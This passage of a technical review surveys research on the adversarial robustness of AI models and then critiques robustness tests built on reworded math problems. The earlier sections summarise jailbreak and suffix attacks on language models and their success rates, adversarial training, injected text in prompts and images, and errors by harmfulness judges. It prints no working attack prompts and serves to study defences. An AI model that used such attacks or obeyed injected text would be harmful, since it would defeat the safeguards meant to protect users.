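For other collections, the line is new score = 0.64 × (original score) − 6.3. A model with 60% adversarial accuracy on the original images should score about 32% on the new ones, and a model with 70% about 38.5%. A perfect original score would correspond to 57.7%. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues predict a ceiling of 43% under such shifts for existing training methods. That ceiling is an extrapolation and would not apply to a method that departed from the line.

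Some methods departed from the line. One lost 46 points when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Another ranked 70th on the original attack test but third overall on the changed ones, because it did unusually well against unfamiliar attacks. On shifts where the relation was already weak, it weakened further when Li and colleagues left out the less accurate models, so the line is least reliable for the models developers would most want to use.

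The comparison also included two models that other researchers had trained to withstand corruptions. One of them had 83.5% accuracy on shifted images without an attack, but 1.0% on the original images under attack. The model that ranked first under attack had 76.0% accuracy on shifted images without an attack.

### Model size and adversarial training in language models

The research organisation FAR AI released the first version of its study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, in July 2024. Howe, Zajac and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters on simple classification tasks, such as detecting spam. They attacked the models by adding ten tokens to the end of each text. One attack tried random tokens until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. A stronger attack used the gradient to guide its choice of tokens.

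They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that the attack makes wrong. If initially wrong answers stay wrong, adversarial accuracy is clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). A model with 96% clean accuracy and a 25% attack success rate would then have an adversarial accuracy of 72%.

Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better, but the effect was weak and noisy. Using a slightly earlier pretraining checkpoint could change a model's robustness as much as making the model ten times larger.

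*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), the later version of the study, adds the newer Qwen2.5 models, more tasks and a third attack. Larger models were still not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests more consistently under attack, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training they had already received.

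Each round of adversarial training consisted of attacking the current model, adding 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and training on a mixture of clean and attacked texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or rose. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

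How much of this protection reached other attacks depended on how the attack differed:

- Training on the gradient attack also protected models of all sizes against a weaker attack that builds its added text token by token.
- When the added text moved from the end to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, but small ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
- When the added text moved to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. (Howe and colleagues ran this expensive test only once per model.)

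The last result resembles what happened to BiDAF in 2017, when Jia and Liang moved their misleading sentence to the start of the passage. Models with up to a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest in the study still learned a defence that depended on position.

Training on the random attack and testing on the gradient attack gave opposite results in the two versions. In the 2024 version, the gradient attack's success rate after four rounds of training was below 25% against models with more than 100 million parameters, but stayed near 70% or above against smaller ones. Howe and colleagues suggested that this transfer might emerge as models get larger. In the later version, the attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. The training procedure changed between versions, so neither result is a safe basis for predictions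 about bigger models.

Howe and colleagues also calculated how much computation an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate on the spam task as the defender trains for longer. For every model size, doubling the defender's computation increased the amount the attacker needed by less than a factor of two. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if this continued, defence might eventually require less computation than attack. That forecast concerns classifiers facing an attack they trained on, and the balance was worse for the defender against a new attack.

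### Chat models and attacks outside their training

The same pattern appears in chat models. Hu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B in several ways and attacked each version with 100 harmful requests. The table shows success rates for three of their five attacks, then the share of requests for which at least one of the five worked. The last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

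| Training | Gradient search | Random character changes | Fluent generated prompts | Any of five attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Altered embeddings | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Altered embeddings and attacked prompts | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
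| Generated prompts with altered embeddings | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Training on altered embeddings nearly eliminated two of the attacks but hardly affected the third, in which a second language model writes prompts that would naturally lead to a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the two averages in the objective. A better search around the training examples does not find these prompts, because they are not small changes to those examples.

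The paper's own method, in the last row, trains on prompts from such a generator and also alters the embeddings. It has by far the lowest overall attack success rate, and the result was similar for Qwen2.5-14B (18%, against 75% for the best alternative). But the same technique produced the prompts for both training and testing. The fall from 88% to 32% therefore shows the effect of adding a known attack to T, but is little evidence of how the model would handle an attack that nobody has thought of. In the fourth row, for example, training on generated prompts alone left the model open to random character changes.

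Attacks on chat models are hard to evaluate because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoided this problem by studying models that score text, such as those that rank search results or rate a chatbot's replies. An attack on a search model, for instance, succeeds if an irrelevant passage ends up above a relevant one, which a program can check.

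They too found that training against one type of attack often failed to protect against others. For example, robustness to swapped words did not extend to attacks that insert new text. Training on several types together could protect against a single attack better than training on that attack alone, and it also improved performance on the ordinary task. They tried 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps to avoid overstating robustness by using a weak attack.

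### Capacity, longer reasoning and random changes

If adversarial training covers only the attacks a developer thought of, greater model capacity might provide more general robustness. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, analysed a simplified one-layer model that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. They derived a bound in which the size of the shift the model can safely tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so four times the capacity doubles the tolerable shift. Simulations gave an exponent of 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5.

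Capacity here means the width of an attention head, which is one component of the model. The shift is a change in the kind of regression problem. Tests on 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters supported the theory only qualitatively, and models that could not learn from examples in the prompt gained no robustness from size. These findings do not contradict the FAR AI results, which concern text edits that an attacker chose for their effect on one model.

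Letting a model reason for longer before it answers may also make it more robust. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two reasoning models from 2024 that had not been adversarially trained for the tasks. In one test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked section of text that the attacker controlled. As the models reasoned for longer, attack success often fell towards zero. This did not happen with requests for harmful information, where the attacker could look for a wording that the rules did not clearly forbid.

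*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that longer reasoning also makes open models more robust, but that the effect reverses when the intermediate reasoning steps count as well as the final answer. This is plausible, since a longer text has more places where something can go wrong.

A version of o1 that accepts images was also vulnerable to altered pictures, 46% of which fooled it with little reasoning and 39% with the most. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, think that reasoning helps only if the model can already follow instructions on attacked inputs, and that adversarial training provides this ability. They tested three related models that take images and text, with and without an instruction to ignore any text inside the image. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the attacker is further from getting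 the desired output. After 300 steps of the attack, the instruction raised this loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the model with the most adversarial training. It made almost no difference for the model with some adversarial training (7.0 and 7.2), and the attack succeeded against the model with none. Longer reasoning may therefore supplement adversarial training more than replace it.

Many users need protection only from accidental changes, such as typing errors or a different prompt layout. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, noticed that such random changes often push a model's internal values in a consistent direction. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when one of these values is above zero. The value is 1 for a prompt whose right answer is "yes" and −1 for a prompt whose right answer is "no". After random changes, the values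 average −0.2 and −2.2. Both have moved down by 1.2, so adding 1.2 restores the right answers. If the averages were −0.5 and 0.5 instead, the values would have moved in opposite directions, and no single correction would restore both answers.

Zhou and colleagues estimate such corrections from pairs of original and altered prompts, without needing the right answers. The corrections helped in some cases but not others in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main tests use only tasks on which random changes had already lowered the score, so they do not show how much an average task would benefit. An earlier study of 52 tasks, which they cite, found that ordinary fine-tuning, even on varied prompts, did not consistently improve robustness. The correction is meant to improve average accuracy on altered prompts, and an attacker could still search for the changes it handles worst.

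### When the judge meets unfamiliar text

Hu and colleagues scored responses with StrongREJECT, a language model that rates how harmful a response is, and counted an attack as successful if the rating passed a threshold. Distribution shift can also make this kind of judge less accurate. Developers check it against human ratings of typical responses, but attacks can produce garbled text, a different model may write in another style, and some topics are harder to judge than others.

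*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures the resulting errors using five attacks on four open models. People labeled 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful, and agreed in only about 22% of cases. The paper also tests four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of attack and model. Their average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%, and it varied by combination. When the attacker repeated a harmful request without altering it, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

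Such errors can change which attack looks strongest. The study corrects a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of responses marked as harmful that really are:

| Attack | Reported success | Precision | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 28% |

These numbers are invented, but the study found a similar reversal. In one comparison, an attack that makes random character changes over thousands of attempts had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected rate. Each attempt is another chance for the judge to err, and one error is enough for the attack to be counted as successful.

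The correction is rough. If the judge marks ten responses to one request as harmful and each independently has a 20% chance of actually being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Multiplying by precision would give 20%. The authors therefore recommend collecting several marked responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

The near-chance accuracy also applies only to responses that StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful, because people labelled no others. This sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. It also leaves out harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often successful attacks go uncounted.

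Judge error matters most when comparing defences, because a defence can change how a model writes. The study did not test adversarially trained models. If StrongREJECT misjudges responses from one version of Llama3-8B more often than those from the other, judge error accounts for part of the difference between their success rates of 88% and 36%.

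## Mathematics problems reworded and renumbered

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem and compute the new right answer when someone changes the numbers, whereas measuring attacks on chat models requires a judge, who may be wrong about which answers are harmful. Researchers have still disagreed about what lower scores on changed problems mean, and they have found mistakes in the changed problems.

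### School problems turned into templates

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates by replacing names, objects and numbers with variables. They gave each variable a range of permitted values and set conditions, for example that the answer must be a whole number. They then filled in every template 50 times to produce 50 test sets of 100 questions each.

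GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions, which add one or two clauses to a question. One question asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes. The first added clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and the second gives a discount on bills over $10. In another version, called NoOp, the added clause is meant to be irrelevant.

They tested 25 models, most of them small. The table shows five.

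| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

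New names alone had little effect on average, while new numbers lowered scores more. Scores also varied among the 50 test sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered scores the most. In one such problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted those five from the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

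### Chance and larger numbers

With only 100 questions, chance alone can move a score of 80% by about 8 points in either direction. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov show that scores on the 50 sets vary no more than they would by chance.

Ivanova and colleagues also tested each model's change in score from the original questions to those with new names and numbers. Only four of the 25 changes were statistically significant, three drops and one gain. Two of the four may come from copying errors. The published results give Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the new questions, 25.6%, though they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also have the same score. When the researchers considered several models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

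Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who understands a question should solve it whatever names it uses, so an ideal reasoner's score would not vary. They therefore treated the score on the 100 original questions as a fixed number. They accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. The critics' approach is better for estimating how much accuracy fell, because the original score is a noisy measurement. But the reply suggests a more direct test, which is to take the questions a model got right and count how many it gets wrong after a harmless change.

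Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their statistical model allows for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 unrelated problems:

logit P(right) = a + uₜ + b·v

Here uₜ is how easy template t is for the language model, and v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. If b is zero, the variants are no harder than the originals. The estimate of b differed significantly from zero for eight of the 20 models. This count does not correct for having tested 20 models, about one of which would show a significant difference by chance even if b were zero for all of them.

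They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. To allow for this, they added a term for the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in a question, which rises by 1 when 50 becomes 500. The effect of being a variant was then no longer significant for four of the eight models. When Długosz and colleagues asked for a short computer program instead of a worked answer, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference.

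The template published in *GSM-Symbolic* permits only totals between 100 and 500, although the original question involves 62 toys. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would complete the question's three calculations correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points, although the estimate comes from a single template.

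The drops may still be real, because with only 100 original problems, a true loss of three or four points would often not be statistically significant. The evidence fits a small average decline in 2024 models, due partly to harder arithmetic, but it does not support a general conclusion about reasoning.

### Clauses that might be relevant

The drop on NoOp questions was statistically significant for every model, but it may have occurred because a reasonable reader could think the added clause matters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their NoOp questions, so the study used 945 new ones with clauses that Opus wrote. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

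GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and kept only 117. For example, it kept a clause saying that some boys were siblings of some girls, but rejected one saying that a review had changed three of a player's baskets from three points to two. On the 117 questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

With so few questions, a loss of a few points could go unnoticed. A model also selected the clauses, and it may have favoured those that models find easy to ignore. Opus was a more lenient judge and kept 36%, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Ambiguity therefore probably explains most of the effect in these three models, but it does not explain every error in the original study. For example, o1-preview subtracted 10% when a question gave current prices, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before and asked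 what Liam should pay now.

### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

The baker's problem from the start of this report, with 6 trays of 12 rolls and 50 rolls sold, shows how different these edits are:

| Edit | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| New names | A potter fills 6 shelves with 12 mugs each and sells 50 | 22 |
| New number format | Half a dozen trays with a dozen rolls each | 22 |
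| Irrelevant fact | The bakery opened 3 years ago | 22 |
| New numbers of similar size | 7 trays of 11 rolls, 40 sold | 37 |
| Larger numbers | 64 trays of 125 rolls, 5,870 sold | 2,130 |
| Extra step | The baker gives away half of what is left | 11 |
| Contradiction | The baker sells 50 rolls, which is all of them | No solution |

A model that had memorised the answer "22" could pass the tests in the first three rows without solving anything. New numbers rule this out, but they can also make the arithmetic harder, as the dispute over *GSM-Symbolic* showed. Adding steps makes a problem harder for anyone, so a lower score on the longer problems is not by itself a sign of fragility.

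*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changes only names and number formats, in 677 pairs of questions. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses six kinds of edit that keep the answer and one that adds a contradiction. *Magenta* (2026) reports that rewording the 2026 problems of AIME, an American school competition, lowered a 375-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 90.0% to 86.7% and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 80% to 70%. The set has only 30 problems, so the larger model lost one problem and the smaller model lost three. The paper adds that changing the numbers would be a stronger test of whether questions had leaked.

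*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) counts logical errors separately from calculation errors to account for the difficulty of the arithmetic. Even the mildest change of numbers raised the rate of logical errors by about 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 for Mistral 7B, but only about 1 for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B. This pattern is consistent with some models having seen the original questions in training. Calculation errors became more common as the numbers grew.

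### Automatic renumbering

Writing templates by hand is slow. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, had the open model GPT-OSS (120B) do most of the work. One question says that Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes the solution as a formula, a + a/d, with a = 48 and d = 2. A program checks that this gives the known answer, 72.
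2. The model lists which numbers may change and under what conditions.
3. It proposes new values, here a = 30 and d = 5.
4. The program puts these into the formula and gets the new answer, 36.
5. The model lists the words to replace, so that "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many", and the program makes the replacements.

The last step can go wrong when a question mentions the same quantity twice. If a story about chairs that seat two people repeats the number later and the edit changes only one mention, the text no longer matches the new answer. Further automatic checks removed suspect questions. On GSM8K, only 732 of 1,885 questions (39%) remained after all the steps, compared with over 90% on MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of simpler problems.

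| Data set | Model | All original questions | Renumbered questions that passed the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% |
| | Gemma 4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% |
| MAWPS | GPT-OSS (120B) | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| | Gemma 4 (31B) | 94.5% | 98.3% |

Barker and colleagues report drops on GSM8K of 12.2 points for GPT-OSS, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 25.8 for Gemma 4. They measure all three drops from 100% because they renumbered only questions that had been answered correctly, but GPT-OSS was the model that had answered them. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original questions, so it solved at most 86.3% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS got right. If the 732 surviving questions are typical of those 1,885, Gemma 4 lost at most about 12 points, and by the same calculation DeepSeek-R1 lost at most about 7.

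On MAWPS, all three models did better on the renumbered questions than on the full original set, presumably because the selection process had removed questions that were hard or had faulty answers.

The 12.2-point drop for GPT-OSS is more meaningful, since it had solved every source question. Some of the drop may still come from luck on the first attempt, faulty renumbering or answers that the scoring program could not read. Barker and colleagues did not check all the questions by hand. They also used 2,000 GSM8K questions, but the test set has only 1,319, so some must come from the training set, which the models may well have seen.

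### Two rates for reworded theorems

In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) directly measured how often models go from a right answer to a wrong one when a problem is reworded without changing its correct answer. They took 103 theorems from the library of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and used GPT-4o to reword each one in up to eight ways. Nine models then judged whether each statement was true or false. Lean had verified only the original statements. For the rewordings, Thomas and Thomas relied on algebra software, fixed templates and human reviewers.

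| Type of rewording | Example or description | Average failure rate of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Connective | "If and only if" becomes "exactly when" | 22.2% |
| Definition | "Prime" becomes "has exactly two divisors" | 8.7% |
| Order of comparison | √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x | 8.3% |
| Equivalent statement | The same fact in other mathematical language | 7.3% |
| Wording | Synonyms | 5.3% |
| Active and passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" | 5.2% |
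| Quantifier | Another way of saying "for every n" | 4.0% |
| Notation | "n mod n" becomes "n % n" | 4.0% |

The semantic consistency rate, another name for worst-case accuracy, is the share of theorems for which a model answers every version correctly. On the first 50 theorems, which provide the main results, it ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82% for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o.

Most of that range follows from the models' average accuracy over all versions. With six versions per theorem, the approximate number that Thomas and Thomas use, the independence baseline is that average raised to the sixth power:

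| Model | Average accuracy over all versions | Independence baseline | Semantic consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 80% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 70% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 66% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 40% | 50% |

DeepSeek V3 and Haiku differ by about 10 points in average accuracy. If a model's errors on different versions of a theorem were independent, this difference would produce a 40-point gap in consistency rates, more than the 32 points observed. Thomas and Thomas reached the same conclusion by shuffling each model's right and wrong answers among the theorems 10,000 times. The real consistency rates averaged about 9 points higher than the shuffled ones, because a model that fails one version of a theorem is more likely to fail another.

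The conditional inconsistency rate is how often a model gets at least one rewording of a theorem wrong, among the theorems it gets right in their original wording. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 original statements right but gets a rewording wrong for 18 of those, while model B gets 70 right and a rewording wrong for 7. Model A has the higher consistency rate, 72% against 63%, because it gets more of the original statements right. But its inconsistency rate is 20%, against 10% for model B, so rewording a theorem that model A got right is more likely to produce a wrong answer.

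Model A might still be at a disadvantage if the extra theorems it knows are harder. Thomas and Thomas therefore also compared the models on the 43 theorems that all nine got right in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 got a rewording wrong for two of these theorems (4.7%), and Haiku for 18 (41.9%). An ordinary test would not have shown this difference. Haiku's published rates imply that it got 48 of the 50 original statements right, so its low average accuracy comes almost entirely from the rewordings.

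Like worst-case accuracy, the second rate depends on the number of rewordings. If Haiku's failures were unrelated, a failure rate of about 9% on individual rewordings would be enough to produce a 42% rate over six of them. Repeated runs on the same prompts showed that few of Haiku's failures were random. In the full set of 103 theorems, 84 were shared, and the rates on those were 9.5% for DeepSeek V3 and 41.7% for Haiku. This is only partly a new test, because the full set includes the first 50 theorems. Most of the other models were too close together to rank.

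### A test on which every statement is true

All the theorems are true, so a model that answered "true" to everything would score perfectly on both rates. Thomas and Thomas also tested eight models on five false statements, each in five versions. DeepSeek V3 called 32% of these true, more than any other model, compared with 8% for Haiku. A tendency to answer "true" may therefore explain some of DeepSeek's apparent consistency, although 25 items are too few to say how much.

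A larger check paired each of the 50 theorems with a subtly false version, but it covered only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku. When a rewording changed a right answer to a wrong one, the theorem was usually a true one:

| Model | Inconsistency rate on true statements | Inconsistency rate on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.8% | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.6% | 14.6% |

Haiku did worse than Sonnet on both true and false statements, so a preference for one answer cannot explain the whole difference between them. But Haiku failed much more often on true statements than on false ones, which suggests that it leans towards "false" when a wording is unfamiliar. DeepSeek V3 may lean the other way, so the ninefold difference between it and Haiku probably overstates how much they differ in handling rewording.

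### Rankings that change with the type of rewording

No model was best on all eight types of rewording. When the two sides of a comparison changed places, GPT-4o made no errors and Sonnet failed 16.7% of the time. When a definition replaced a term, GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Sonnet 6%.

Any single robustness score therefore depends on how many items of each type the test contains. In a test with only these two types, GPT-4o would rank above Sonnet if comparisons made up more than about 19% of the items, and below it otherwise. Test designers may unintentionally determine the ranking by their choice of mix. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* avoids choosing weights by judging a model on its largest drop across all types of edit. But that result still depends on which types the test includes, and the largest of several noisy drops tends to overestimate the true largest drop.

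The evidence for the reversal between GPT-4o and Sonnet is weak. The full set contains only 24 comparisons, and Sonnet failed two of them. One failure was on whether 0 ≤ √x for every real x. Lean defines the square root of a negative number as 0, which makes the statement true, but in ordinary mathematics that root is not a real number. Sonnet was inconsistent, since it had accepted the same claim in another wording, but its answer of "false" is defensible.

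### Wrong paraphrases in the test

Some rewordings of the theorems were wrong. One original theorem stated that if a number divides each of two others, it also divides their sum. GPT-4o reworded this to say that a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part, which is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. The answer key still listed the statement as true, so models that correctly answered "false" were marked wrong. People checked 15 connective rewordings and found errors of this kind in seven. Removing those seven cut the failure rate for connective rewordings from 22% to about 11%.

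To find such errors automatically, Thomas and Thomas flag any reworded problem that most models get wrong despite having solved the original. The threshold is at least six of nine models, or at least three of four. They reason that several models are unlikely to make the same mistake at once, so the answer key is more likely to be wrong.

They applied the check to 129 groups of school problems from MathCheck, a benchmark that *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* (2024) introduced. Each group contains a problem and a paraphrase. The check flagged four paraphrases as wrong, and removing those groups changed the ranking:

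| Model | Both versions right, all 129 groups | Both versions right, without the 4 flagged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 95.3% (1st) | 98.4% (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% (2nd) | 95.2% (4th) |
| Claude Haiku | 93.8% (3rd) | 96.8% (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.0% (4th) | 96.0% (3rd) |

Removing four groups changed the ranking because the models were almost tied. GPT-4o was one group ahead of Haiku before the removal and two behind afterwards.

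However, the check cannot distinguish an incorrect paraphrase from a correct but difficult one. GPT-4o matched the answer key on three of the four flagged items, and the other models failed all four. Thomas and Thomas conclude that the faulty items had inflated GPT-4o's score. But if a paraphrase was correct and only GPT-4o understood it, discarding the item removes a success that GPT-4o earned. Their description of the flagged items does not rule this out. In one item, the original said 0.5 hours a day, the paraphrase said 30 minutes, and all four models failed to convert the units. That is the models' mistake unless the paraphrase dropped a unit that the solution needs.

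The check can also miss real errors. Reading 40 of the groups by hand revealed four other faulty paraphrases, including one that changed "four times as old" to "four times more". The models' answers to these matched the key, so the check did not flag them. Agreement among models is an easy way to choose items for people to inspect, but a poor reason to delete items automatically, especially when the aim is to find which model handles difficult wordings best.

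## Elementary questions asked repeatedly and in close variants

In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 then-current models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar ones, of which 57 families are text-only and 79 include images. Each model answered every question six times, without tools, so the results show both whether a model gets the same question right every time and whether it also gets close variants right.

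### Choosing questions that models fail

Kelly and colleagues started from social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models and identified 23 skills, such as counting objects, sorting lists and following strict instructions. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four runs.

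For each seed they wrote four variants, changing the names, the order of the clauses or the look of the image. Each variant also had to cause at least one failure, this time in a panel of seven models. This produced 315 families of five questions, which went through three checks:

1. Four people answered each seed with only pen and paper or a blank text file. Kelly and colleagues dropped the 64 families whose seed fewer than three people had solved.
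2. They audited the rest for ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and variants that changed the task, and removed 115 of the 251 remaining families.
3. They dropped one variant from each family. If the audit had flagged one, they dropped that. Otherwise they dropped a redundant variant that models solved often, which makes the test slightly harder.

People answered the surviving seeds correctly 90.8% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because the first check kept only seeds that people had done well on. Nobody tested people on the variants, which make up three quarters of the exam.

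The variants also differ more than paraphrases do. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants use different pictures and ask for the colours of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of every word on a whiteboard. These are new questions of the same type, so some may be harder than others.

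### Scores from six runs

A model with some randomness in its output can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer service agents, introduced pass^k because such agents have to succeed every time.

If c of n runs were right, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

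pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and is zero if k is larger than n. Suppose a model is right in five runs out of six. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them leave out the wrong one, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33.3%. Every choice contains a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%.

| Right runs out of six | pass@1 (one try) | pass@4 | pass^4 |
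|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, also gives a simpler formula, (c/n)^k. When five of six runs are right, this formula gives 48.2%, which shows how much the choice of formula matters with so few runs. With 20 runs per task, as in that benchmark, the two formulas give similar results. A model that is right 19 times scores 80.0% by the first formula and 81.5% by the second.

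Family pass^4 multiplies the pass^4 scores of the four questions in a family. It estimates the chance that 16 runs, four on each question, are all correct. If a model answers three of the questions correctly in all six runs and the fourth in five of six, it is correct in 23 of 24 runs (95.8%), but its family pass^4 is 33.3%.

### Separating chance from the choice of variant

A low family score can come from variation between runs or between questions. Suppose model A always solves three questions in a family and never solves the fourth, while model B has a 75% chance of being right on every run of every question. Each model gets 75% of single tries right, and their family pass^4 scores are nearly the same, at 0% for model A and 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%, for model B. Taking the majority answer over several runs would usually help model B, but it would not help model A, which misses the same question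 every time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) accordingly treats consistency across identical runs and robustness to changed conditions as separate properties. *Brittlebench* (2026) shows how to measure them by splitting the variance in scores into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and variability between runs. If p is the probability of a correct answer to one question, the variance between runs is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, and the variance between variants is the variance of p within the family. Model A has a variance of 0 between runs and 0.1875 between variants. For model B, the two values are reversed.

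The split requires several runs per question, since a single wrong answer could have either cause. More runs and more variants reduce the random error in both parts, but they do not remove the effect of a choice that applies to every answer, such as the scoring method (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, 2026). One such choice in Humanity's First Exam was to have Gemini 3.1 Pro grade all the answers.

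### Small differences that grow

The table shows seven of the 18 models, each at its highest tested reasoning effort. The independence baseline here is the single-question pass^4 score raised to the fourth power, so it already accounts for a model repeating its mistake on the same question.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
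| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
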